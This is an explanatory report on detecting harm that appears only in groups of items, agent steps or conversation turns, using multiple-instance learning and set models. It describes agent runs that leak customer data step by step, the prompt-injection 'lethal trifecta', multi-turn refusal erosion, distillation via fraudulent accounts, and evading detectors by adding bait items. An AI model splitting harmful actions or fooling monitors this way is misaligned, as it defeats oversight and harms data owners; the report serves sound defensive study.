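# Detecting harm in groups of items, steps and conversation turns

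## What does it mean for harm to exist only in a group?

Moderation systems and AI safety filters mostly judge one item at a time, such as a message, an image, a product, or an action by an AI agent (a language model that uses tools like file access and email). They miss some harms because each item is acceptable on its own and only the combination is harmful. To catch these harms, a detector has to judge the whole group. The main family of methods for learning to do this from examples is called multiple-instance learning.

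On 18 September 2017, the British broadcaster Channel 4 News reported that Amazon's "Frequently bought together" feature was suggesting products on the pages of certain chemicals that could be combined with them to make explosive or incendiary mixtures. The broadcaster called the ingredients "innocent on their own", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 329*. They were legal to buy, according to the Reuters story in Fortune's *Amazon Reviewing Its Site After Being Found to Suggest Bomb-Making Ingredients* (2017), and a second feature, which lists what other customers also bought, showed more components on some of the same pages. Three days before the broadcast, a home-made bomb had injured 30 people on a London Underground train.

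Amazon answered that it sold only products that comply with UK law and was reviewing its website "to ensure that all these products are presented in an appropriate manner" (TNW, *Amazon's recommendation engine offers a shopping list for making bombs*, 2017). The promise concerned how products appear together, since no single listing had broken a rule. In *Anatomy of a Moral Panic* (Idle Words, 2017), the blogger Maciej Cegłowski argued that the alarm was misplaced. He wrote that the people who buy these things together are hobbyists and chemistry teachers, and that an accessory Channel 4 had taken for a weapon part has an ordinary use in the hobby. The two accounts describe the same basket but differ over the buyer's purpose. A detector that sees only the items can't determine that purpose, so it will get some groups wrong however good it is.

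### Items, groups and joint harm

An item is one unit that somebody can judge alone. A group is several items judged together: a set if their order does not matter, a sequence if it does. The item label is the verdict on one item without the others, and the group label is the verdict on the whole. Write the group as G = (x₁, …, xₙ), with a(xᵢ) for the label of item i and Y(G) for the label of the group, where 0 means safe and 1 means unsafe. The group shows joint harm when

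a(x₁) = a(x₂) = … = a(xₙ) = 0, and yet Y(G) = 1.

An early version of this definition for AI models, in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), covers pairs of a harmless image and a harmless text, such as a view of the ground from a rooftop and a request for encouragement to explore new worlds. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such pairs from the easier ones in which the image or the text is unsafe on its own. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several images, each of which complies with community guidelines on its own.

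Whether a conversation or an agent's run can contain joint harm depends on how much context the judge of each item sees. In this report, that judge sees no other items. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer records, reads the emails, saves a working file and sends a message containing the raw customer data. The paper defines "safety drift" as a run in which every action looks safe in its immediate context although the run as a whole violates a safety property. The annotation instructions of *StepSafe* (2026), by contrast, require every unsafe run to contain a particular action at which the run becomes unsafe. Both can describe the same leak, because a judge who sees only the last email will pass it, while one who has read the whole history will call it unsafe.

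*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) gives another definition, based on scores. The session must violate a policy, a single-turn scorer must stay below its threshold on every turn, and some scorer with access to the history must cross its own threshold. This definition can be measured, but it depends on the quality of the scorers. A session with one plainly bad message can qualify if the single-turn scorer misses it, and a harm that no history-reading scorer can yet detect does not qualify.

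### Four ways for a group to be harmful

Joint harm is narrower than harm in a group, because a group can also be harmful because of a single member. Airport staff stop a suitcase for one knife, even if everything else in it is allowed. Similarly, an agent's run can be harmful because of one erroneous payment among many sound steps. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go wrong without any attacker, gives each run an overall label and a separate list of risky steps, which may contain only one. When the harm comes from a single *hidden item* like this, the group label is the largest of the item labels.

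Weak signs of harm can also add up. In this *accumulation*, each item has a small score, but the sum crosses a threshold. Forty silent phone calls in a week are harassment, though any one of them could pass for a wrong number. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three rival laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude as training data for their own models. A typical prompt asked only for careful, well-reasoned data analysis. Tens of thousands of variations on it, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at one narrow capability, suggest an attempt to copy that capability.

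In a *combination*, the harm depends on which items occur together. For example, a pharmacist may dispense either of two medicines but refuse to dispense both together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three capabilities that are common in agents and dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the content that make the agent send the data to the attacker. Counting an agent's tools isn't enough to detect this combination, because an agent could have ten tools for reading private data and no way to send any of it out.

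Finally, harm can depend on the *order* of events. It is legal to drink a bottle of wine after driving home, but not before. For an agent, Dhodapkar and Pishori give the example of reading a document that contains credentials and then sending an email. If the agent had sent the email first, it could not have leaked the credentials, because it had not yet read them. In conversations, the order that matters is often the direction the turns take. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) contains dialogues about an image, such as one in which a user first asks what a person in a red jacket is doing and, two turns later, which part of the rock might fail under weight. Each dialogue has a safe version with the same structure and visual details, in which only the turns that carry the intent differ.

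A judge that looks at items one at a time can detect a hidden harmful item but not joint harm, even if it judges every item perfectly. It would flag the knife in the suitcase. But if a group of n items is harmful only in combination, it would label each item "safe". It would give the same n labels to a harmless group of the same size, so no rule applied to those labels can tell the two groups apart. Graded scores carry more information than yes-or-no labels, and a detector can add them up, but a detector that does this is already judging the group.

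Real cases mix these kinds. Mishra and colleagues list five types of risk that build up over a conversation. Splitting a forbidden procedure into innocent questions is a case of combination. The slow drift of a session's goal and the gradual wearing down of refusals are cases of direction. Leakage of personal facts is partly accumulation and partly combination. In the fifth type, a user plants misleading policy-like instructions in the chat history. This may not be joint harm, since a judge of single turns might well catch the planted message. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) divides risks more finely, into ten mechanisms with ten four-turn dialogues each. The mechanisms include fragments spread over turns, a pronoun that refers back to risky content, pressure that grows within a relationship, and consent that changes midway.

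### How to measure a detector

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested monitors on 72 agent runs, 38 with a violation and 34 without. Their own monitor keeps track of the whole run: how sensitive the data is that the agent has read, how powerful the tools are that it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. For comparison, a language model judged each step with no memory of the earlier ones. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

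| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged | Harmful runs missed | Harmless runs flagged | Harmless runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-run monitor | 36 | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| Single-step judge | 20 | 18 | 13 | 21 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful groups that a detector flags. The whole-run monitor flagged 36 of 38, or 95%, and the single-step judge flagged 53%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless groups that a detector flags, which was 12% for the monitor and 38% for the judge. *Precision* is the share of flagged groups that are harmful, which was 36 of 40, or 90%, for the monitor and 20 of 33, or 61%, for the judge. These differences probably overstate the monitor's advantage, because the rules it uses to read an agent's actions also produced most of the labels in the test.

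The single-step judge catches half the violations even though no single step is unsafe, but it also flags more than a third of the harmless runs, so much of its recall comes from flagging runs indiscriminately. The *AUC* reflects these false alarms. It is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. For a monitor that only answers yes or no, the AUC equals the average of its recall and the share of harmless groups it passes. The AUC is 0.91 for the whole-run monitor and 0.57 for the single-step judge.

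The *base rate* is the share of all groups in real traffic that are harmful. Recall, false-positive rate and AUC do not change with the base rate as long as the kinds of harmful and harmless cases stay the same, but precision changes a lot. More than half the runs in the test above were harmful, whereas only 3.6% of the prompt-response pairs in the corpus of *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) are. If the same whole-run monitor checked 10,000 runs with that share of harm, it would catch about 341 of the 360 harmful runs and flag about 1,134 of the 9,640 harmless ones, so its precision would drop from 90% to 23%.

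The complaint in Idle Words was also essentially about a base rate. The algorithm suggests a combination only after thousands or tens of thousands of people have put it in their baskets, and there are far fewer bombers than that.

### What a label on the whole group hides

One reason to label groups, even though item labels give more detail, is that an item may have no settled label on its own. *BraveGuard* (2026), a method for training monitors of agents that operate computers, labels complete runs because the safety of an action may depend on the files the agent opened before it and the network traffic that came after.

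Another reason is that people can often judge a whole when they cannot identify which part makes it harmful. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), five psychologists looked for risk of self-harm or harm to others in 662 simulated conversations. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.79 for conversations and 0.60 for turns. More than one psychologist marked 426 of the conversations as unsafe. In 61% of those, they placed the onset of risk at the same turn, and in a quarter they placed it more than one turn apart. Another measure of agreement, Gwet's AC1, reverses the ranking, with 0.80 for conversations and 0.88 for turns, probably because most turns are safe, which pushes the two measures in opposite directions. The disagreement over onset does not depend on which measure is used.

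The final answer often shows whether an agent run failed at its task, but finding where it failed takes more work. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts needed about 84 hours to make 184 annotations, and they were unsure of 15 to 30% of their first verdicts. Often several agents in a team had made mistakes.

Under their test, a step is the culprit if correcting it would have turned failure into success; if several steps qualify, the earliest counts. The test gives odd results for joint harm. When three capabilities are dangerous only in combination, removing any one of them removes the danger, so all three are culprits and choosing the earliest is only a convention. When someone makes forty silent phone calls, removing one changes nothing, so no call is a culprit. Which item caused the harm is clear when a harmful item is hidden in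 the group, but in other cases there may be no answer.

Even where an answer exists, models are poor at finding it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave current models failed runs from the same collection and asked for the responsible step. The best accuracy was 52% on short runs (9 steps on average) and 39% on long ones (29 steps on average). Models' internal activations contain some of the information that their answers miss. A simple classifier trained on the activations of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, found the right step in 48% of the short runs, while prompting the same model found it in at most 14%. But the classifier was trained on step labels, which a collection with only group labels doesn't have.

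A single "unsafe" label on a finished run also leaves out timing. *StepSafe* distinguishes three moments in an unsafe run: the first action that reveals preparation for the harm, the first action that is itself unsafe, and the first action that makes the harm real, for instance by causing a leak or an irreversible change. These moments can coincide or be many steps apart. A monitor that is meant to step in has to act before the third, which the label doesn't identify.

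## What does multiple-instance learning assume, and does joint harm fit it?

Multiple-instance learning (MIL) began with a problem in drug design. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, tried to predict whether a molecule smells of musk. A molecule changes shape as its internal bonds rotate, and it has the smell if at least one of its shapes fits a certain binding site. People can smell the molecule, but they can't observe which shape fits. Each training example therefore had a single label for the molecule and a list of its possible shapes, which were unlabelled.

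The paper compares this to a locksmith working out what kind of key opens a supply room. The staff hand over their key chains but won't point out the right key, and the locksmith isn't allowed near the door. If a key chain comes from another business, where nobody can open the room, the locksmith can rule out every key on it.

The algorithm that did best described each shape by 166 measurements and searched for a box, meaning a range for each measurement that matters. It grew the box from one starting shape until the box held at least one shape of every musk molecule and no shape of any other molecule. It classified 89% of the molecules correctly. A simpler algorithm did much worse because it drew its box around all the shapes of the musk molecules, as if every one of those shapes had the smell. The two collections had only 92 and 102 molecules.

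In MIL, a labelled group is a *bag*, and the label of interest is "positive", which here means harmful. Each item has a hidden label yᵢ, either 0 or 1. The *standard assumption* is that a bag is positive exactly when at least one of its items is positive:

Y(G) = max(y₁, …, yₙ).

A negative bag label means that every item in the bag is negative, but a positive label means only that at least one item is positive.

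### Why joint harm breaks the standard assumption

The standard assumption fits a group that contains a hidden harmful item, such as the knife in the suitcase. Joint harm violates it because the group is harmful even though the item labels are all 0, which makes their maximum 0.

The standard assumption can hold only if every harmful group contains at least one item that never occurs in a harmless group. The hidden labels don't have to match a human judge's view of each item, so a learner can label such an item positive even if a judge would call it harmless. The pharmacist's two medicines don't meet this condition. Patients take each of them safely without the other, so each occurs in negative bags and must have label 0. A bag with both must then be negative too, although the combination is harmful.

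The formula can work for sequences if each item is a *prefix* of the sequence instead of a single step. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) use this approach to train a model to find the first mistake in a chain of mathematical reasoning when the only label is whether the final answer was right. The first prefix is the question with the first step, the second is the question with the first two steps, and so on. A prefix that contains an error still contains it after more steps, so the label of the whole chain is the maximum of the prefix labels, as the standard assumption requires. The same could be done for a conversation or an agent's run, as long as later steps can't undo the harm. If an agent reads customer records and then leaks them in an email, the prefix that ends with the email includes both steps and is unsafe. But each item is now a group of steps,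 and the model that scores it has to recognise joint harm without any help from the pooling step.

### Assumptions that fit more kinds of harm

Weidmann, Frank and Pfahringer (2003), in *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems*, replaced the single hidden label with several types of item. Write N_c(G) for the number of items of type c in the bag. They defined three assumptions, each more general than the one before:

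- *Presence-based*: N_c(G) ≥ 1 for every required type c.
- *Threshold-based*: N_c(G) ≥ t_c for every required type c.
- *Count-based*: t_c ≤ N_c(G) ≤ z_c for every required type c.

When the presence-based assumption requires only one type of item, it is the same as the standard assumption, so it covers a harmful item hidden in a group. When it requires several types, it describes a combination. Weidmann and colleagues give the example of a door with several different locks, which opens only for a key chain that has a key to each. *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, by Foulds and Frank, uses the example of beach photographs. A beach has both sand and water, while sand alone suggests a desert and water alone an ocean. Willison's "lethal trifecta" of agent capabilities is also a combination, with three required types.

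The threshold-based assumption suits harm that accumulates from similar items. For example, forty silent phone calls are items of one type, with a threshold of forty. When some items are stronger signs of harm than others, the *weighted linear threshold* assumption, also in the review by Foulds and Frank, fits better. Each item has a weight that counts towards harmful or harmless, and the bag is positive if the total is high enough.

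None of the four kinds of group harm needs the upper limits of the count-based assumption, but those limits are useful where one item makes another acceptable. Suppose an agent may make a large payment only if somebody approves it during the run. A harmful run then has at least one large payment and at most zero approvals. Foulds and Frank also describe a rule that requires any r out of k types, which Weidmann's three assumptions can't express. This rule would suit a policy such as "any three of these five warning signs".

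Harm that depends on order fits none of these rules. A bag records which items occur and how often, so "drive home, then drink the wine" and "drink the wine, then drive home" are the same bag. Adding a time to each item restores the order, but the rule then has to compare the times of two items, which counting types doesn't do.

Algorithms built on the standard assumption look for items that never occur in negative bags, so Weidmann and colleagues call them "doomed to fail" on the wider problems. They tested this on artificial data in which each item was a string of bits and a type was a particular pattern at the start of the string. Each training set had 50 positive and 50 negative bags. Diverse Density (Maron and Lozano-Pérez, 1997), which relies on the standard assumption, classified over 99% of new bags correctly when one type was required. It did so badly with two or three required types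 that Weidmann and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

Their own method splits the space of items into regions with a decision tree, counts how many of a bag's items fall in each region, and trains an ordinary classifier on the counts. With an extra step that discards irrelevant features, it reached 87 to 100% accuracy for two or three required types. When a positive bag had to contain an exact number of items of each type, its accuracy ranged from 57 to 99% and was worst where many of the bits were irrelevant. These tests were easier than real moderation would be, because each type was one exact pattern and about a third of the negative bags in the two-type tests lacked both types, which makes them easy to tell from positive ones.

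### How a model turns items into one verdict

An assumption states how the group's label arises from its items. A model also needs a rule for combining information from the items, which the MIL literature calls *pooling*. In the simplest form, a network gives each item a score pᵢ between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula combines the scores. The table shows three such formulas and their results for a group with one obviously harmful item, a group with many weak signs of harm, and a long harmless group.

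| Rule | Formula | One item at 0.99, 99 at 0.01 | 40 items at 0.05 | 100 items at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max pᵢ | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ pᵢ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Noisy-OR | 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) | 0.996 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

Taking the maximum score catches the glaring item but misses the weak signs. Taking the mean nearly misses the glaring item, because the other scores dilute it. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) points out that with the maximum, one harmless item with a mistakenly high score is enough to cause a false alarm. Noisy-OR treats the scores as independent probabilities that each item causes the harm, and computes the probability that at least one does. It is the only one of the three that adds up weak signs, but it also adds up the small scores in a long harmless group, which gives that group a score of 0.63.

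The alternative is to pool vectors. The network f turns each item into a list of numbers hᵢ, the pooling step combines these lists coordinate by coordinate, and a second function g classifies the result. If one medicine has the vector (1, 0) and the other has (0, 1), two boxes of the first add up to (2, 0), while one box of each adds up to (1, 1). g can then flag only the groups in which both coordinates are above zero. If each medicine had just a score of 0.5, both groups would add up to 1 and g could not distinguish them.

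Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a weighted average of the vectors in which the model learns the weights:

z = Σ aₖhₖ, where aₖ = exp(w·tanh(Vhₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(w·tanh(Vhⱼ)).

The learned matrix V and vector w turn each item's vector into a single number. The exponential makes that number positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. The function g then scores z. This method, called *attention pooling*, was tested on 100 images of colon tissue, cut into small patches around cell nuclei. It classified 90% correctly, against 84% for the maximum of patch scores and 86% for the mean of patch vectors. But an image was positive if it contained at least one cell of the relevant kind, so the gain is evidence that attention pooling is better at finding hidden items, not that it is better at detecting combinations.

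This kind of attention doesn't compare items with one another. *Deep Multiple Instance Learning with Distance-Aware Self-Attention* (2023) notes that the model computes each weight independently, and so still treats the items as independent. The rest of the group affects an item's weight only when that weight is divided by the total.

### Four items that defeat a sum of scores

Consider four actions by an agent:

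- A: it reads the customer records.
- B: it emails somebody outside the company.
- C: it reads the staff salaries.
- D: it posts on a public website.

A with B is harmful because the records can leak. A with C is safe because the agent only reads, and B with D is safe because the agent has nothing confidential to send.

Suppose a detector gives each action a score s and flags a group when its highest score exceeds a threshold t. It must flag A with B, which requires s(A) > t or s(B) > t. But it must also pass A with C, which requires s(A) ≤ t, and B with D, which requires s(B) ≤ t, so no choice of scores meets all three requirements.

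A sum can still handle these three verdicts. Let A and B score 1, let C and D score 0, and set the threshold at 1.5. But C with D is harmful too, because the salaries can leak. The sum now has to satisfy four conditions:

s(A) + s(B) > t
s(C) + s(D) > t
s(A) + s(C) ≤ t
s(B) + s(D) ≤ t

Adding the two harmful lines gives s(A) + s(B) + s(C) + s(D) > 2t. Adding the two safe lines gives s(A) + s(B) + s(C) + s(D) ≤ 2t. These contradict each other, so no choice of scores and threshold satisfies all four lines, however much data the detector is trained on.

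The contradiction also applies to other pooling methods. All four groups have two items, so the mean is half the sum and fails too. Noisy-OR fails because it exceeds a threshold exactly when the sum of −log(1 − pᵢ) exceeds a corresponding threshold. Even attention pooling fails if g is linear, meaning that it flags the group when u·z + b > 0 for some fixed u and b. If eₖ is the weight of item k before division by the total weight, then multiplying the condition by that total, which is positive, gives Σ eₖ(u·hₖ + b) > 0. Each term depends on only one item, so this is again a sum of item scores compared with a threshold, here zero. Ilse and colleagues placed the pooling step directly before the last layer of their networks, so such a model could not represent the leak if its last layer were linear. Foulds and Frank report a similar equivalence for weighted averages of item scores. Pooling vectors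 with a nonlinear g can avoid the contradiction, as in the example of the two medicines.

The presence-based assumption fits the example. A and C belong to the type "reads confidential data", B and D belong to the type "sends something out", and a group is harmful if it contains both types. This rule also makes A with D and B with C harmful, which is correct here. When forbidden pairs follow no pattern, as with many drug interactions, an item has to belong to several types at once and the list of types can become long.

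Whether trained models learn the right rule is a separate matter. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built three artificial tests in which a wrong rule fits the training data and then fails on the test data. In two of them, every negative training bag contains a conspicuous but irrelevant bait item, and the test data move the bait to the positive bags. A model that has learned "no bait means harmful" will then get everything backwards, with an AUC near 0. The remaining test has no bait. Positive bags contain two types of item, and negative training bags contain one or two items of a single type. In the test data, the negative bags have 35 to 40 items of that single type, which should catch a model that counts items when it ought to check for both types. These are the test AUCs of three of the models:

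| Model | One type required, with bait | Two types required, with bait | Two types required, changed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net (maximum of item scores) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| Attention pooling | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL (a transformer) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

As expected from the argument above, the maximum handles one harmful type perfectly but can't handle two. Removing the bait didn't change its AUC of 0 in the middle column, so the bait isn't the cause. Attention pooling had a training AUC of 0.999 in the last test but did no better than chance when the counts changed. It had learned to detect an accumulation instead of a combination, the same mistake as judging an agent by how many tools it has. None of the models Raff and Holt tried did well on all three tests.

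The bait was deliberately easier to learn than the true rule, so the results show what these models can learn, not how often they go wrong on real data. This still matters for safety because if a detector treats the absence of some harmless item as a sign of harm, an attacker can get past it by adding that item. Raff and Holt mention that such attacks have worked on commercial antivirus software.

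### Right about the group, wrong about the items

A MIL model can label every bag correctly and still mislabel the items. This matters because moderators usually want to know which items led to a verdict, and many MIL models seem to show this, since they score items on the way to judging the bag. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, give a simple example under the standard assumption. Every bag contains one positive and one negative item, so all bags are positive and their labels don't distinguish the two kinds of item. A model that calls every item positive gets all the bags right but half the items wrong, and one that swaps the two labels also gets all the bags right but every item wrong.

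In a milder version of this, all the scam conversations in a training set come from one gang and open with the same friendly greeting, and no other conversation opens with it. A model may then learn to flag the greeting.

Jia and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that harmless items also appear in negative bags. Formally, there must be a fixed number M such that, for any set of harmless items that occurs in the data, the chance that a bag is positive and contains one of them is at most M times the chance that a bag is negative and contains one. Sabato and Tishby's example violates this condition because it has no negative bags. Jia and colleagues pool scores with a weighted average in which item t has a weight proportional to exp(pₜ/α), so higher scores count for more. A small α brings the result close to the maximum, and a large α brings it close to the mean. They prove that if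 their condition and the standard assumption hold and α is small enough, only the true item labels minimise the expected training loss, leaving aside items that practically never occur.

In their experiments, a model trained with the plain maximum soon gave meaningful scores only to the last prefix, which contains the whole chain, and a constant score to all the earlier ones. Those scores are enough to judge the chain but not to find the mistake. With the weighted average, a model trained on human-annotated data came close to one trained on step labels, though it had only one label per chain. The method was also tested using the correctness of the final answer as the label, which is noisier because some chains reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. It then averaged 40.2 out of 100 on a test of finding the first mistake, and the best rival averaged 38.1. The theorem doesn't help with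 joint harm, because the standard assumption doesn't hold and there are no positive items to recover.

Joint harm limits what attention weights can explain. Ilse and colleagues offer the weights as a "proxy" for item scores and give two examples. In a bag of 13 handwritten digits, positive because it contains a nine, the model gave high weights to all the nines. In a tissue image, the weights largely matched the cells that experts had marked. *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also describes the weights as a proxy that most attention-based MIL networks can provide. But a group with joint harm has no positive items like the nines or the marked cells, so a high weight can't mean "this item is harmful".

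A large weight may not even mean that the item counted towards harm. The weights add up to 1 in every group, so even in a harmless pair at least one item has a weight of 0.5 or more. The weights also don't show which way an item pushes the verdict, and an item with a large weight can push it towards "safe". Before the weights are divided by their total, reading the customer records has the same weight whether the agent then emails an outsider or reads the salaries, so the weights can't show that the pair matters. And if a model has learned to react to something missing, as in Raff and Holt's tests, there is no item whose weight could show this.

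A more direct check is to delete items and run the detector again. This works like the test for the culprit in a failed agent run and has the same limits. Deleting one item at a time can identify both actions in the leak, but the reviewer would have to delete many of the silent calls at once. The check shows which items the detector depends on, but those items are the cause of the harm only if the detector has learned the right rule.

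## Which models can represent harm that depends on how items relate?

A sum of scores fails on the agent's four actions because it keeps only one number per action. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proposed a model that keeps a whole vector for each item and leaves the verdict to a second function:

f(G) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)).

This is vector pooling with a sum as the pooling step. The encoder φ, which processes one item at a time, and the second function ρ are usually neural networks. The sum is the same in any order, so f is a *set function*, meaning its value doesn't depend on the order of the items.

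To solve the four-action example, give each action its own coordinate. Reading the customer records (A) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), emailing an outsider (B) becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and reading the salaries (C) and posting publicly (D) take the third and fourth coordinates. If z is the total, let ρ(z) = z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ and flag the group when this is above zero:

| Group | Total z | z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
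| A with B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | harmful |
| C with D | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | harmful |
| A with C | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | safe |
| B with D | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | safe |

Adding z₁z₄ and z₂z₃ covers the other two leaks, A with D and B with C. The formula becomes (z₁ + z₃)(z₂ + z₄), the number of confidential reads times the number of ways the agent sent something out, so two coordinates, one for each count, would have been enough for this rule. When the forbidden pairs follow no pattern, one coordinate per item and one product per forbidden pair still work, but only if the catalogue of items is fixed. Almost every message in a conversation is new, so a message can't have its own coordinate, and φ has to describe it by features it shares with other messages.

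### How long the summed vector has to be

Zaheer and colleagues proved that every set function has this form if the items come from a countable list, such as all possible texts. For items described by real numbers, they could prove it only for groups of a fixed size.

The countable case is of limited practical use. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) explains that the proof numbers all possible items and encodes item number c as 4⁻ᶜ. Every set then has a different total, so a single number identifies the whole group, and ρ can be an enormous lookup table from totals to verdicts. But item 30 changes the total by only about 10⁻¹⁸, and totals that are almost equal can have opposite verdicts. Neural networks can't act as such a table because they compute continuous functions, in which a small enough change of input makes only a small change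 of output.

With continuous φ and ρ, the number of coordinates in the summed vector matters. Wagstaff and colleagues considered groups of up to M single numbers and proved that M coordinates are necessary and sufficient to represent every continuous set function. To show that they are necessary, suppose ρ can compute the largest number in any group from the total. Two groups with the same total then have the same largest number. Removing that number from both groups leaves equal totals, so the second-largest numbers also match, and so on down to the smallest. The total therefore determines the whole group, and no continuous function can encode M independent numbers in fewer than M coordinates without losing information. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021) showed in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* that allowing approximation doesn't remove this requirement. If the vector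 is even one coordinate too short, there are functions for which the model's worst-case error is at least as large as that of always answering 0.

Sved, Nambiar and Siegel (2026) proved in *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* that when each item is described by several numbers, d, a group of n items needs at least d(n − 1) coordinates. They cite an earlier result showing that 2dn + 1 are enough. If a text encoder describes each message by 768 numbers, a conversation of 24 messages needs at least 17,664 coordinates, and 36,865 are enough. A conversation of 400 messages needs at least 306,432.

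But these figures are for a model that must be able to represent every continuous set function. A particular policy may need far fewer coordinates. The leak rule, for example, uses two for a run of any length. When Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks to predict the median of a group, the error stopped falling once the vector reached a certain length. That length grew roughly in proportion to the group's size but stayed below it. The networks had learned to estimate the median for the kinds of data they were trained on, which takes less information than computing it exactly.

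### Representing a rule and learning it

*Deep Sets* can represent relations between items, as the four actions show, but it can still fail to learn them from examples. Its encoder φ processes each item separately. *Improving Set Function Approximation with Quasi-Arithmetic Neural Networks* (2026) states that networks which encode one item at a time "fail to capture the relationships between elements of the set", which is true of φ but not of what the whole network can represent. The 2021 paper by Wagstaff and colleagues gives the example of choosing ingredients for a meal. An encoder that processes one ingredient at a time can't detect that garlic and vanilla clash. The second function ρ can, but it has to learn to do so from the total, and the model's structure doesn't help.

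*What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2019) argues that this takes many training examples. Consider a function g(x, y) that is zero only when x and y are the same, such as the distance between two objects. If g were a sum f(x) + f(y), then f(x) + f(x) would be zero for every x, so f would be zero everywhere and g would be zero even when x and y differ. One of the two networks in Deep Sets therefore has to learn something like a loop over all pairs. In the paper's experiments, networks with a built-in sum over pairs generalised better than Deep Sets on problems of this kind, such as finding the two objects that are furthest apart.

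The theoretical gap between the two designs is less clear. Zweig and Bruna (2022), in *Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks*, constructed a set function that a network over pairs can approximate efficiently, but for which Deep Sets needs a summed vector whose length grows exponentially with the number of items and their dimension. Their proof applies only to networks whose activation functions are analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) showed that without this restriction, the length only has to grow polynomially. Making relations easier to learn is a better reason to compare items directly than this theoretical gap.

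### Comparing items with one another

*Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a set model that updates each item's vector using the others before pooling. For each pair of items i and j, the model scores how relevant j is to i. It turns the scores for item i into weights that add up to 1, averages all the items' vectors with these weights, and adds the result to item i's own vector. This is the *self-attention* used in language models, but without position information, so the order of the items doesn't affect the final verdict.

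The weights here depend on pairs of items, unlike those in the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues. The vector for "emails an outsider" can therefore change when the group also contains "reads the customer records" but stay much the same when it contains "posts on a public website". Even the maximum of the item scores can then flag the leak, because the email's score now depends on what else the agent did.

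Lee and colleagues tested the model on sets of 6 to 10 images of handwritten characters. The model had to count the different characters in each set, which requires comparing images because a single image can't show whether its character appears elsewhere in the set. Encoding each image separately and averaging the encodings gave 44% accuracy. Replacing the average with attention pooling gave 45 to 46%, while keeping the average and adding self-attention between the images gave 57%. The full model used both and reached 60%. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing the images, with very little from better pooling alone.

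Self-attention doesn't always help. In a test of recognising three-dimensional objects from 5,000 points on their surface, separate encoding with plain pooling reached 89% accuracy and the full Set Transformer reached 88%. Self-attention also doesn't make every relation easy to find. In another test, models had to pick out the odd face from sets of eight photographs, in which seven faces shared two attributes and the eighth had neither. The Set Transformer's AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.56 to 0.57 for the simpler models.

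A more direct method is to score every pair. *Janossy Pooling* (2018) applies a function to every ordered selection of k items and averages the results. Deep Sets is the case k = 1. With k = 2, the function can give each forbidden pair a score of 1 and every other pair 0, so the model no longer needs a second function ρ to handle the four actions. The paper proves that, without ρ, scoring k items at a time can represent everything that scoring k − 1 can, and more. Pair scores also help human reviewers, because the highest score identifies two particular items, which attention weights don't do reliably.

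Some harms depend on three items together, but standard self-attention compares two items at a time. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) studies the task of finding numbers in a list that add up to a multiple of some fixed number. It shows that a single attention unit can find pairs, but a whole layer can't find triples unless its number of units, the length of its vectors or its numerical precision grows with the list. The paper conjectures that adding more layers doesn't remove the problem. In experiments on the same task, *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) found that standard attention lagged behind methods that compute over triples, even with more data and more layers.

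Some three-part harms are still easy to represent. An agent with Willison's "lethal trifecta" has one capability of each of three known types, which Deep Sets can represent with three coordinates. It is harder to detect an employee who splits a refused invoice into three payments, because an auditor has to find the three payments, out of several hundred, that add up to the refused amount. Any three might match, and no payment has a type that identifies it as part of the split.

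### What the comparisons cost

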